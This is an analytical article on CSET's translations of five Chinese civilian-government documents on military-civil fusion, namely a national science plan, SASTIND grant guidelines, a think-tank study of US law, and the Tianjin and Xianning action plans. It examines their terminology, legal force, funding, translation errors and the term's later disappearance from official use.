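# CSET's translations of Chinese civilian-government documents on military-civil fusion

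## What military-civil fusion is and which documents CSET translated

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of moving technology, people, money and facilities in both directions between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has translated five Chinese texts on the subject that come wholly or partly from civilian bodies: a national plan for science and technology, a call for research proposals, a think-tank study of American law, and the action plans of two cities, Tianjin and Xianning. In CSET's translation of the national plan, Chinese planners credit joint military and civilian work for the BeiDou satellite navigation system, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and the country's lunar program.

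### From integration to fusion

The policy has a long ancestry. Communist Party leaders promoted civil-military integration (军民结合) from the 1950s, and the phrase had its heyday under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, according to Stone (2021), in *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a glossary for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Integration mainly concerned the defense industry. In 1978 Deng asked arms factories to give at least half their capacity to civilian goods. Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, replaced "integration" (结合, literally "combination") with "fusion" (融合). Audrey Fritz, in CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, dates the first authoritative use to Hu's report to the Party congress of 2007. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

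Chinese writers often use chemistry to explain the difference between integration and fusion. Xiang Qiao, a senior manager at the state aircraft-engine maker, called integration a physical combination, in which forces add up, and fusion a chemical reaction, whose force can be "infinitely great". The strategist Jiang Luming, whom Stone also cites, says fusion extends beyond the factories to science, education, emergency management and new fields such as space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence.

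Xi made fusion a national strategy, and on 12 March 2015 he called for its deep implementation at the annual parliamentary session. In 2017 the Party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and the provinces then set up their own commissions, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat. Fritz counted four uses of the term in the five-year plan for 2011–2015 and ten in the next plan. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Weinstein (2021) described the intended result, "when (and if) finalized", as one national system connecting the PLA, universities, state-owned defense firms, commercial firms and government agencies.

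The two Chinese labels were never clearly separate. In 2007, some months before Hu's congress report, Ye Xuanting and Liu Yun used 军民融合 to translate the American phrase "Civil-Military Integration" in *美国推动军民融合的发展模式及对我国的启示*, an article on American practice and its lessons for China. Chinese scholars often use a third expression, 军民一体化, for American practice, and Xi has used it for the final goal of China's own strategy. Official translations often add to the confusion by giving both older and newer terms the same English name, as The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* points out.

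The think-tank study is a good example. Its author works for the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet. The center's English abstract, *The Legal System of Civil-Military Integration in the United States* (Shen, 2017), uses "civil-military integration" throughout. CSET's translation of what is almost certainly the same study mostly uses "military-civil fusion", even for laws that the US Congress passed. The word "fusion" in an English text is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese writer meant something different from the American concept.

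### Which documents bind, and whom

Chinese officials pass policy down through a hierarchy of documents, and those at each level cite the documents from above. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council set a general direction in "opinions" (意见), sometimes jointly with the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. An opinion can also cover a single sector. Jamestown Foundation's *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion* describes one from December 2017 on defense industry reform. Provincial and city leaders issue opinions too, so readers can't tell a document's rank from the label alone.

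The national five-year plan sets priorities for the whole economy and guides other policies, according to *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS). Ministries then write special plans based on it, each covering one sector or subject. The special plan for fusion in science and technology opens by naming six higher-level documents as its basis. Tianjin's officials cite that special plan, along with the national AI plan and an opinion from their own city. The lowest-level documents are calls for proposals, in which agencies offer money for specific research projects.

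The State Council (2016) issued its plan for science and technology innovation with a notice ordering provincial governments and ministries to "implement it meticulously". The notice is not addressed to companies or universities, which the plan affects later through grants, permits and contracts.

Chinese planners often mark numerical targets as either binding (约束性) or anticipatory (预期性), but many goals for fusion have no number. The special plan describes 2016–2020 as the period in which China would move from "preliminary" to "in-depth" fusion. The *Xianning City Action Plan for In-Depth Development of Military-Civil Fusion (2021-2025)*, which CSET translated, schedules the same transition in Hubei, the city's province, for the following five years, so the goal is an aspiration. Where the Xianning plan gives figures, such as an industry output above 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion), the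 city promises only to "strive" for them.

Responding to a call for proposals is voluntary, but applicants must accept the agency's conditions on secrecy, staff and partners. The think-tank study is non-binding advice to lawmakers, and is of interest because it shows what a government adviser thought China should copy.

### Civilian issuers

A document counts as civilian here if a civilian government body issued it, whatever its subject. All five texts deal with military needs, but none is a PLA textbook, doctrinal text or procurement notice. They are better evidence of what ministries and cities offer the armed forces than of how the PLA would use it.

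The line is not sharp. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) issued the call for proposals, SASTIND's *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects* (2018). CSET describes SASTIND as a civilian agency, yet one that funds commercial and academic research in support of PLA requirements. The special plan is only half civilian. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued it jointly with the Central Military Commission's own science commission, whose deputy director, a lieutenant general, spoke at the press conference, as China Daily's *Military and civilian tech integration possible by 2020* (2017) reported. (The state newspaper's headline, too, has "integration".)

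### The five translations

| Document | Issuer | Level | Chinese text | CSET translation | English version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special plan for science and technology | Science ministry and Central Military Commission's science commission | National, civilian and military | April 2017, public in August 2017 | 24 June 2020 | Full |
| Think-tank article on US law | Development Research Center of the State Council | National | Study of 24 October 2017, reposted 9 January 2018 | About 31 July 2020 | Full |
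| SASTIND research guidelines | SASTIND | National | June 2018 | About 30 September 2019 | Full |
| Tianjin action plan | Tianjin municipality | City with the rank of a province | 2018 | Undated; source archived 18 September 2019 | Summary |
| Xianning action plan | Xianning, Hubei province | City below the province | 2021, "revised draft" | About 11 January 2022 | Full |

The approximate translation dates come from CSET's notes on exchange rates. In CSET's translation of the State Council's innovation plan, the note and the translation have the same date, so the date of the note is a fair guide to the date of translation. The Chinese dates also need some care, because CSET found the think-tank article on a Ministry of Water Resources website, which had reposted it more than two months after the date on the original study. Xianning's plan is marked "revised draft", and CSET's source is the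 website of Chongyang, one of the city's counties, so the final version may differ.

CSET's catalog also includes broader strategies that form the background to fusion but are not devoted to it, such as the 14th Five-Year Plan and the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy (CSET, 2022). The phrase 军民融合 does not appear in the SASTIND guidelines, so a researcher who searched Chinese websites for that term alone would miss them. They belong with the other four documents because SASTIND uses them to pay universities and companies for military research, which is fusion in practice.

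### How CSET translates

CSET hired an outside company, Etcetera Language Group, to translate four of the five texts. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited those translations. He spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency as a linguist, analyst and translation manager, among other roles. CSET usually links to an archived copy of the Chinese source, so readers can check the English even after the original page is taken down. The translations give key Chinese terms in brackets and explain obscure ones in translator's notes. CSET still used the same company and editor for its July 2026 translation of the *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026), from China's industry ministry (MIIT).

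Tianjin's plan is the exception, because Murphy and Lorand Laskai, then a visiting researcher, summarized it in what they call "CSET voice". They translated the technical language word for word and gave the gist of the rest. Readers can rely on the summary for the list of technologies, but can't tell whether the condensed passages originally said "must", "should" or "may".

CSET opens each translation with a short introduction, and its definition of fusion varies between them. In the introduction to the special plan, CSET calls fusion a "two-way flow of technology and other resources" that benefits both the armed forces and the civilian economy. In the Tianjin introduction, CSET writes that the Chinese use the term for "building a US-style defense industrial structure", in which private companies supply the military and find commercial uses for its technology. In the Xianning introduction,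 CSET writes that the policy "encourages" the military to tap private innovation and "allows" companies to sell some military inventions.

These descriptions are compatible but leave different impressions. "Resources" can include students, laboratories and data, and they can flow without a market. "US-style" suggests companies that bid for contracts and may decline them. The US comparison has a basis, since the think-tank article presents American law as a model. But it fits Tianjin's plan only loosely, because the first of the plan's chief tasks is cooperation with a PLA research academy. Some US officials came to describe fusion as a legal duty to hand technology to the army, but none of the three introductions describes it that way.

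### Small errors, and one that matters

The Chinese text, SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南* (2018), is available on a government website. The English title refers to strengthening the defense industry "at the Grassroots Level", but the Chinese 强基 means strengthening the foundation. SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程军工“双百”工艺攻关专项行动项目指南* (2018), a companion call from the same month and project, covers core manufacturing processes for weapons, which have little to do with the grassroots.

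Some of the technical items are also mistranslated. The translator rendered 定解密, shorthand for classifying and declassifying files, as "fixed decryption", which makes a tool for managing secret documents sound like one for codebreaking. Chinese puts no spaces between words, and the translator twice divided a string of characters in the wrong place. A wave-energy generator that moves with the body carrying it became a "wave energy satellite", and cavitation damage to fast-moving craft became "body cavitation corrosion". The grant sizes, numbers of tasks and rules for applicants all match the Chinese, so the translation is more reliable on funding and eligibility than on technical details.

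CSET's translation of the think-tank article gives 2020 as the year Congress passed the Technology Transfer Commercialization Act, two years after the article appeared. The correct year is 2000. The translation of the Xianning plan places an industrial zone in "Hubei", but the Chinese name beside it is 河北省, the northern province of Hebei. Hubei must be right, since Xianning is there. Either error could come from the Chinese original or from CSET's copying, and CSET adds no note to either. The Xianning translation also gives one medical company, 厚福医疗, two English names, "Hope-Full Medical" and "Houfu Medical". This won't matter to most readers, but it could confuse anyone compiling a list of firms that work with the military.

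The translation of 民 matters more. Stone explains that in these phrases 民 usually means "non-military" in a broad sense that includes state-owned factories and public institutions. In the SASTIND guidelines, the translators distinguished "civilian enterprises" (民口企业) from "privately run units" (民营单位). In the Tianjin summary, however, 民口单位 (civilian-sector units) became "private companies", and in the Xianning plan, 民参军 (civilian participation in the military sector) became "private sector participation". English readers will picture start-ups and technology firms entering defense work, but the Chinese wording also covers a state-owned shipyard's civilian supplier or a public university.

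## What the central documents ask of civilian science

Officials wrote the special plan for science and technology mainly for other officials. Li Yandong worked on strategy at the Central Military Commission's science commission, which issued the plan on the military side. He told China Daily that it was the commission's first top-level plan since its founding in January 2016, and called it "an instructive guideline" that would help military researchers make use of the market and of government incentives.

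### The special plan for 2016–2020

The two issuers presented the plan at a press conference on 23 August 2017, when a third of the period it covers had already passed. Some sources date it to April 2017, which is probably when the issuers signed it. The wording fits a date in the first half of that year, because the drafters mention the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, which the Party created in January 2017, but do not cite the national AI plan of July 2017 as a basis for their own. August is the safer date to use, since China Daily reported the press conference that day and the web address of the ministry's file contains the date 24 August.

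The planners begin by listing successes. Besides BeiDou, Tianhe-2 and the lunar program, these include crewed spaceflight, Earth-observation satellites, the Kuaizhou launch system and Micius, a satellite for experiments in quantum communication. State institutions ran all of these, and China Daily described military institutes and corporations as "spearheading" projects of this kind. The list is good evidence that the Chinese state can organize military and civilian scientists around a large project, but weak evidence that inventions from independent companies were reaching the PLA.

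The planners then describe the failures frankly. In CSET's translation, fusion in science and technology "lacks top-level design and macro-level coordination". Departments did not work together, military and civilian research plans did not connect, and nobody had set clear criteria for judging technology transfer. Incentives were too weak, and the channels between the two sides worked poorly. Chinese planners often justify a new plan by listing the faults it will correct, so they may have exaggerated slightly. But they were describing their own field, decades after the Party first promoted civil-military integration, and had little reason to invent problems.

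The planners' remedy was to move from "preliminary" to "in-depth" fusion. By 2020 they wanted to have "basically formed" a joint military and civilian system for innovation. None of the goals includes a figure. The closest is a promise to multiply (倍增) the efficiency of turning research results into products, but the planners gave no baseline. It would therefore be hard to dispute an official's claim in 2020 that the goals had been met.

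### Sixteen tasks, few of them for companies

The plan's full Chinese text, on the website of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, contains 16 tasks in seven groups. Many of the tasks concern public laboratories. The planners want military and civilian bodies to build national laboratories together. They also call for rules on sharing equipment between the state's key laboratories and their defense counterparts, with a published list of what is open to outside users. They want the armed forces to adopt suitable civilian technical standards, and civilian industry to adopt suitable military ones.

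Joint projects are the mechanism most likely to affect an ordinary civilian scientist. Military and civilian officials are supposed to assess major research projects together before funding them, so that military needs can influence the work from the start. The planners apply this process to part of the National Key R&D Program, one of China's main sources of civilian research money, in fields from electronics and remote sensing to modern agriculture and public safety. A materials scientist at a public university could join a project whose aims the military had helped to set without signing a contract with the PLA.

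Two new funds were to support this work. One, for basic research, would mainly pay for defense projects and help apply civilian findings to military use. The other would be part of an existing national fund for commercializing research. The planners gave no amount for either. They told local governments to spend more and suggested loan subsidies and venture capital as ways to bring in private money.

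The plan contains little on AI and never uses the Chinese term for it, 人工智能. The closest items are "intelligent unmanned" technology (智能无人), the first of eight fields for frontier research, and "brain science and brain-inspired research", which the planners wanted among the major projects for 2030. The news site DefenseMirror called the latter "brain-inspired intelligence", and The Strategy Bridge listed AI among the plan's priorities. Both readings are fair, since unmanned systems rely on AI, but the plan is not an AI program. The State Council published a separate AI plan on 20 July 2017, and Stanford University's DigiChina project soon released it in English as *Full Translation* (2017). Tianjin's officials drew on both national plans for the program summarized in CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*.

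Three of the 16 tasks in the special plan involve foreigners. The planners encourage Chinese institutions to set up laboratories abroad and to found joint research centers with technologically strong countries. They also want to recruit senior scientists from overseas and have Chinese think tanks work with foreign ones. A US executive order of May 2020 defined fusion as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that this describes technology transfer in general and misses the core of the Chinese policy (CNAS, 2021). The special plan mostly supports the objection, because 13 of its tasks concern sharing within China and none mentions theft or diversion. Still, a foreign university invited into one of the joint centers would have good reason to ask what its Chinese partner does for the military.

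The plan's orders are addressed to government departments. Military and civilian science administrators "must" (要) set up a joint process for carrying out the plan and divide the major tasks among themselves. They "may" (可) also write matching plans. For companies, the plan uses "encourage" (鼓励) and "guide" (引导). It offers tax deductions for research spending and faster depreciation of equipment, and promises easier market access for civilian participation in the military sector. Defense plants that open their facilities to outsiders are mostly to negotiate the terms with them on market principles.

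The plan ended in 2020, but the policy continued. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* reports that Chinese planners again made fusion a priority for 2026–2030, although Beijing was by then saying little about it, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

### Grants for defense research

SASTIND's call for proposals is much more specific. The agency attached its guidelines to a notice of 6 July 2018 that encouraged universities and research institutes to apply. The guidelines group the work under six themes. Five together contain 17 "key tasks" and 24 "incubation areas", and the sixth supports university research in defense-related disciplines. Applicants for a key task must produce something that can be tried out or used, such as a proof-of-concept prototype, a software system or a technical standard, while an incubation area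 requires only a theory, a method or an account of some mechanism.

Several items clearly involve AI. Under the theme of detection and autonomous control, SASTIND wanted machine learning, big data and intelligent sensing applied to weapons and equipment. The incubation areas include cloud-based recognition and tracking of targets in complex scenes by several systems working together, and "intelligent inference and decision-making methods" for virtual battlefields that span several domains of warfare. Under a theme on brain-machine intelligence, SASTIND offered money for control methods that combine human and computer judgment, and for exoskeletons that adapt to the wearer. The security theme includes an automated search for vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices.

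SASTIND put target recognition, battlefield decision-making and shared human-computer control among the incubation areas, where it expected ideas and paid less. The items that sound most alarming to a foreign reader were therefore early-stage research in this call, though the firmware search was a key task. China may still have had more advanced systems, since SASTIND or the PLA could have paid for them through other programs, including secret ones. The list dates from 2018, before large language models were of much practical use, so it is a poor guide to what the agency would fund today.

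### One application, step by step

Private organizations, and civilian companies that the central government does not run, must apply to SASTIND through the defense-industry office of their own region. For example, a private AI laboratory in Hangzhou that wants to lead a project on target recognition would have to apply through Zhejiang province's office.

The laboratory also needs a partner. SASTIND requires any civilian or private applicant that leads a project to include a defense-industry organization that would or might use the result, such as an institute that designs missile seekers. Incubation projects may involve no more than two organizations, so a university that had helped with the research could not take part. If the defense institute led the project instead, the laboratory could join as the second member, and the partner requirement would not apply.

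The project leader must be a permanent employee with a professional title of at least "deputy senior" rank. Such titles are common in Chinese universities and state institutes, and probably less so in young companies. The leader can't also be running another defense basic research project in 2019. The proposal must explain why the research question is strategic, fundamental or cutting-edge, and the application falls under SASTIND's secrecy rules. The regional office then checks the application's quality and is supposed to keep down the number of proposals and the sums requested.

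If SASTIND approves, the state pays RMB 1–3 million (about $140,000–$430,000) over two to three years, or between $48,000 and $214,000 a year. The laboratory may have to share this with its partner. The money would matter little to a large technology company, but for a small firm, the introduction to a defense customer might be worth more than the grant.

A key task such as the firmware search pays more, at RMB 3–5 million (about $430,000–$710,000), and allows three organizations. It is also harder to win, because the proposal must cover everything in the task and meet all of its performance targets, and each regional office may put forward only one lead applicant per key task. The targets are not in the public guidelines, so the laboratory would have to ask the regional office for them.

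The grant sizes also give a rough idea of the scale of the whole call. The last column of the table shows what it would cost to fund one project for each key task and incubation area.

| Theme | Key tasks | Incubation areas | Cost (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent detection and autonomous control | 4 | 4 | 16–32 |
| Brain-machine intelligence and biology | 6 | 5 | 23–45 |
| Information security and communications | 2 | 5 | 11–25 |
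| Power sources | 4 | 7 | 19–41 |
| Dynamics of complex systems | 1 | 3 | 6–14 |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 75–157 |

At CSET's rate of seven yuan to the dollar, the total is about $11–22 million. This figure is an illustration, not SASTIND's budget. The limit of one lead applicant applies to each office that forwards proposals, not to SASTIND, so the agency could have funded several projects on one topic and none on another. The total also excludes the sixth theme, which offers university grants of RMB 500,000–1 million each and awards of up to RMB 2 million for prize-winning research teams. Even so, SASTIND would have to fund a great many more projects for the program to be large.

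### American law as a model

The think-tank article from the State Council's Development Research Center argues for better Chinese laws on fusion. It starts from a 1994 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration*, which Chinese writers on fusion still cited 25 years later, according to The Strategy Bridge. The article adopts the report's definition of fusion as the merging of the defense industry and the larger commercial economy into one national base of technology and industry.

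In CSET's translation, this strategy has three components. "Civilian-to-military" means that the armed forces buy commercial products and drop special standards where ordinary ones will do. The author reports that the Pentagon reviewed more than 30,000 military standards and raised the share of civilian ones from 25% to 95%. "Military-to-civilian" means that defense inventions find commercial uses. The author's main example is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets contractors own what they invent with federal money, giving them a reason to sell it. The third component is developing dual-use technologies, which are designed for both markets from the outset. The author thinks that a country with many military inventions should encourage their commercial use, but that dual-use development is the better way to expand its technology base.

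Some of the legal history is wrong. The article credits the Federal Acquisition Reform Act, which it dates to 1994, with raising the limit for simplified purchases to $100,000. Congress did that in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, and passed the Reform Act two years later. The article also says that under Bayh-Dole the US government's only right to an invention is to use it free of charge. The government also keeps "march-in" rights, which let it make the owner license the invention to others in certain cases, and which a Chinese official could have cited as an American precedent for compulsion.

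The article advises Chinese lawmakers to settle what fusion is before they promote it, because "an infinitely expanded definition will not be practical." This was a reasonable worry in October 2017. Two months earlier, the special plan's issuers had published a list of fusion projects that included new drugs, infectious diseases and farming. The Strategy Bridge reported in 2019 that Chinese officials and companies sometimes used the label too freely. The article also warns against leaving fusion to a coordinating body with no specific agency responsible for carrying it out. This may be a polite criticism of the coordinating commission the Party had set up in January 2017.

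Near the end, the author states that the "ultimate objective" of fusion is national defense. This statement introduces a list of limits on the market, though out of context it could sound like an admission that the civilian benefits are a pretext. The author says China should protect secrets, restrict exports of advanced weapons and high-tech products, keep some capabilities inside the armed forces and give defense contracts priority. The science ministry's vice minister Huang Wei put the balance differently at the press conference for the special plan, where he spoke of a rich nation and a strong military together. The article is one adviser's opinion, and it doesn't settle which aim comes first when they conflict.

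The American model has a more basic problem. The author treats cooperation between US companies and the Pentagon as a result of legislation, but The Strategy Bridge describes it as growing over decades, beginning in the Second World War, through partnerships that companies could refuse. If that is right, China could copy the statutes and still not get the same cooperation.

### Persuasion, payment and compulsion

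None of the three documents obliges a private company to hand over technology. The article is meant to persuade lawmakers, and its proposals are mostly friendly to business: competition between prototypes, compensation for the losers and more protection for small firms. The exception is priority for defense contracts. If China adopted the American rules described in the article, a supplier might have to fill a military order first in wartime, or keep working on a weapon during a dispute with the government. Those duties would apply to firms that had already signed a defense contract, and would concern deliveries more than know-how.

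SASTIND provides the funding, and only those who apply for it take on duties. A laboratory that accepts a grant has to deliver the promised results. The guidelines do not cover who owns those results, but the separate SASTIND regulations that applicants also have to follow probably do.

The special plan has elements of all three. It directs science administrators, promises money to researchers and tries to attract companies. Public laboratories come closest to a duty to share, since the plan calls for binding rules on access to their equipment. Some findings from companies with state research grants might also reach military researchers, because the plan calls for closer links between the civilian and defense systems for reporting research results. It does not explain how these links would work, and they would affect only state-funded research.

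US officials who speak of a legal duty to share technology with the PLA therefore need to cite another source for that duty. On informal pressure, The Strategy Bridge judged in 2019 that Chinese companies could hardly refuse the military as openly as American ones can, and that the state could probably take technology by force if it had to, though it had economic reasons not to. It also found that some of China's leading technology companies did less defense work than one might expect, at least on public evidence. Others were keen to work with the military. Baidu, best known for its search engine, had set up a joint laboratory with a state defense conglomerate to apply AI to military command and control, and Yunzhou Tech, which makes uncrewed boats, openly advertised its interest in working with the armed forces.

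## What two local plans set out to do

Tianjin and Xianning both turned the national policy into local tasks, but they had very different things to offer the armed forces. Tianjin, a large port near Beijing, makes rockets and designs computer processors. Xianning, in Hubei province, offered composite materials, emergency equipment, vegetables and herbal medicine.

### Tianjin's routes into the PLA

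Tianjin's plan covers 2018–2020, with a look ahead to 2025. City officials wrote it to carry out the national AI plan and the special plan in Tianjin. They wanted to have a platform for joint military and civilian innovation by 2020. It would serve six defense industries: space, aviation, nuclear, shipbuilding, weapons and military electronics.

Research institutes are the most direct route from civilian AI to the PLA. According to CSET's summary, the city wanted to cooperate more closely with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, especially in advanced AI, on subjects including drones and "intelligent operating systems". It also wanted the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the PLA Information Engineering University to work more with two innovation centers in Binhai, a district of the city. Officials planned to recruit teachers and students from several institutes, including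 the Binhai branches of Peking University and Zhejiang University, so a computer science student at a civilian university could end up working on a defense project without joining the military.

Companies would have a separate route into the military sector, which the officials called a "through train" for civilian participation. The city would build a platform where local firms could bid for PLA-related research and production contracts, with guidance from the science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science commission. For example, a firm that makes machine-vision software for loading and unloading ships, one of the applications in the plan, might learn through the platform that a military unit needs object-recognition software, and bid to supply it. The summary mentions no requirement that firms offer their technology, but CSET condensed these passages too much to rule one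 out.

Much of the technology in the plan was moving from the defense sector into civilian use. NUDT developed the Kylin operating system, which a Tianjin company now produces and sells. The officials also wanted to use NUDT's research on connected devices to set up a testing center in Binhai for military networks, traffic systems and elderly care. The rockets and the Rainbow series of drones come from subsidiaries of a state-owned space conglomerate. None of the producers named in CSET's summary is a large internet company, so the plan is better evidence of a city building on its existing defense industry than of the PLA absorbing China's commercial AI sector.

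The officials also wanted to add a "Military Sub-Cloud" to the Tianjin Cloud, a smartphone app for local news and government services. The new section would provide information for recruiting and defense education, though an English reader might take the name to mean a computing service for the armed forces.

### From processors to sniper rifles

Tianjin's officials wanted to replace foreign computer hardware and software with the city's own products. They planned to speed up sales of the Phytium processor and the Kylin operating system, and to develop a supercomputer chip with at least 256 cores, the units that carry out calculations in parallel. The chip would handle deep learning and other AI work as well as traditional scientific computing. It was meant for China's exascale system, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second. A chip's speed cannot be judged from its number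 of cores alone. The plan also set requirements for operating frequency, peak performance and energy efficiency, but CSET's summary gives no figures for them.

For use at sea, the officials wanted underwater drones, control systems for uncrewed vessels, and gliders that measure temperature, salinity and water quality. The gliders seem suited to oceanography, but they can also have a naval use. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, researchers at a joint laboratory in Qingdao fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to hunt submarines.

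The plan's most striking dual-use technology is the brain-computer interface. Researchers would record brain activity, for instance while a person looked at something, and use machine learning to find patterns that a computer could turn into commands. Tianjin's officials wanted to apply this method to wheelchairs for disabled people, automatic sniper rifles, uncrewed vehicles and entertainment. They hoped to complete the research and begin selling products by the plan's end in 2020. This was optimistic, since SASTIND was still treating shared human-computer control as early-stage research that year.

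Other items have little to do with AI or, apparently, with defense. The officials wanted robots that remove rust from ships' hulls, and they promoted plastic recycling as a commercial use of space technology.

### Export controls and money

CSET writes in its introduction that the plan focuses particularly on self-sufficiency and on blunting foreign export controls. Self-sufficiency is a theme throughout the document. The officials wanted to "break the monopoly of foreign technology" in fiber-optic lasers, and they included a long list of "independently controllable" (自主可控) products, meaning those that do not depend on foreign suppliers. But export controls appear only once in the summary, in an item on machines that polish optical parts with extreme precision. The city aims to "ameliorate the impact of export controls" that keep foreign makers from selling their best polishing machines to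 Chinese buyers. The customers would be makers of spacecraft, weapons and civilian optics.

This passage is good evidence that by 2018 the controls were causing enough trouble for a city to plan around them. It doesn't show that the controls failed or that Tianjin built the machines. A supporter of controls could cite the difficulty Tianjin admitted, and an opponent could cite the substitute it planned.

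CSET also writes that the plan is "silent on how its objectives will be funded," but its own summary contradicts this. Near the end, the officials promise to seek central government subsidies and to use sources such as the Haihe Industry Fund, which the city had created in March 2017. They also encourage banks to offer suitable financial products and would let qualified companies issue bonds.

The remark is fair in a narrower sense, because the summary gives no budget for the plan or any of its projects. The Haihe fund was to start with 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) of city money, and the city hoped to attract another 500 billion from outside investors. But the fund was meant for advanced manufacturing in general, in Beijing and Hebei as well as Tianjin, and readers can't tell from the plan how much of it would go to military-civil fusion.

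### Xianning's composites and vegetables

The *Xianning City Action Plan for In-Depth Development of Military-Civil Fusion*, translated by CSET, covers 2021–2025 in a city made up of one district, one smaller city and four counties. It starts from the principle "give priority to the military, put the military first" (军事优先,军为首要). The plan aims to make Xianning a rear base for the armed forces and a center of military logistics, with a supply chain that covers research, production, purchasing, storage, delivery and recycling.

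The targets are mostly industrial. The city aimed for output above 20 billion yuan from the "military-civil fusion industry" and research spending of 2.5%, presumably of revenue, at the main companies involved. It wanted 50 companies in reserve that either supply the military or adapt military technology for civilian use. It also wanted five to ten leading private suppliers worth more than 500 million yuan each, 20 high-tech firms, and five to eight platforms for dual-use research.

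The city's plan specifies industries for only half of its output target. It sets minimums of 2 billion yuan for new military materials, 3 billion for intelligent military equipment and 5 billion for emergency response and safety. The other 10 billion could come from anything the city chose to count.

Xianning's companies would supply composites for ships and aircraft, hydraulic and electrical machinery, and medical goods. The town of Chibi already had a national base for the emergency-response industry, and officials wanted to add "emergency response culture and tourism" to it. The farming counties would grow, process and deliver vegetables, grain and chilled food. Kania (2023) gave the more usual picture of fusion in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, telling a US congressional commission that the policy had concentrated particularly on new frontiers and emerging technologies.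 That description fits Tianjin much better than Xianning.

### Old industries under a new label?

A skeptic could read Xianning's plan as ordinary industrial policy labeled as military-civil fusion. The officials say they based its layout on the industries the city already had, and most of the companies they name are existing local firms. CSET compares the plan's support for leading private companies to that in other Chinese industrial policies. The city also had a reason to use the label, since its first specific goal is to climb in a ranking of fusion capabilities, probably Hubei's ranking of its own cities. Counting an existing food processor or bandage maker as part of the fusion industry would be an easy way to do that.

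There are good reasons to take Xianning's plan seriously, though. Armies need food, medical supplies and emergency equipment, so a logistics base serves a real military purpose even if nothing in it is advanced. One of the named companies, CSSC Emergency Response, belongs to China's state shipbuilder. The timing also suggests that the city wanted more than an attractive label for its factories, since it could have found a safer one. By 2021 the central government had largely stopped using the term "military-civil fusion" in public, and the United States was penalizing companies for their part in the policy. The timing is weaker evidence, however, because Hubei's planners were still using "fusion" and Xianning's officials answered to them.

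Xianning probably did relabel existing businesses, but the relabeling may have had some military value, since a city with a list of suppliers knows whom to call in an emergency. Meeting the output target wouldn't show that value, because a company's civilian sales may count toward it. Records of contracts with the PLA would be a better test.

### How the term disappeared

The national five-year plan of 2016 gave military-civil fusion its own subsection and singled out the sea, space and cyberspace for major projects. About three years later, officials began to use the term less in public. Xi Jinping seems to have last used it publicly in 2019, and the official English version of that year's defense white paper translated it as "aligning civil and military endeavors". The premier's annual work report had included the term every year since 2014 but omitted it in 2020, Ho reported in *Has China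 gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*

The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 omitted the phrase "military-civil fusion". Provincial planners mostly did the same. Shandong's previous plan had a whole section on fusion, but its new one used the term only in the name of a demonstration zone in Qingdao. The 15th Five-Year Plan, issued on 13 March 2026, doesn't use it either.

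Liza Tobin, who was director for China on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, credits American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China in *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). The timing fits, since senior US officials attacked fusion in speeches in October 2019 and January 2020, shortly before the term vanished from the work report. Tobin knows the American side firsthand, but she was describing the success of a policy she had worked on. Neither The Wire China nor the article in The Diplomat cites a Chinese official who gives this reason.

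The motive is easier to see with companies. The National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund dates from 2018, and China's finance ministry is one of its largest shareholders. The Wire China found at least 18 listed companies that had hidden the term "military-civil fusion" in the fund's name in recent shareholder reports. Some deleted the characters, and others replaced them with asterisks. No company in China is registered under the shortened name.

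### The policy under other wording

Many observers expected the policy to continue after the phrase fell out of use. The Party's leaders published their proposals for the 14th plan in October 2020, and both Janes' *China to deepen civil-military fusion in 14th Five-Year Plan* and Defense One (2021) linked the proposals to the fusion strategy. Chan, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, noted that the final plan still included pledges to encourage private companies to work with the defense industry.

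The 2026 plan can be compared more closely with Xianning's, because Xianning's officials had used both the old label and much of the new vocabulary. Chapter 56 of the official text, which the National People's Congress (2026) published in its gazette, closely matches parts of Xianning's plan.

| Xianning, 2021, under the fusion label | National plan, 2026, without it |
|---|---|
| Fusion should serve an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" | The same phrase is the subject of the chapter's title (一体化国家战略体系和能力) |
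| Defense and economic strength should rise together | The same aim (促进国防实力和经济实力同步提升) |
| Military and local authorities as one (军地一体), peacetime and wartime combined (平战结合) | Military and civilians as one, peacetime and wartime as one (军民一体、平战一体) |
| Civilian participation in the military sector (民参军) | A "green channel", or fast track, for the same thing |

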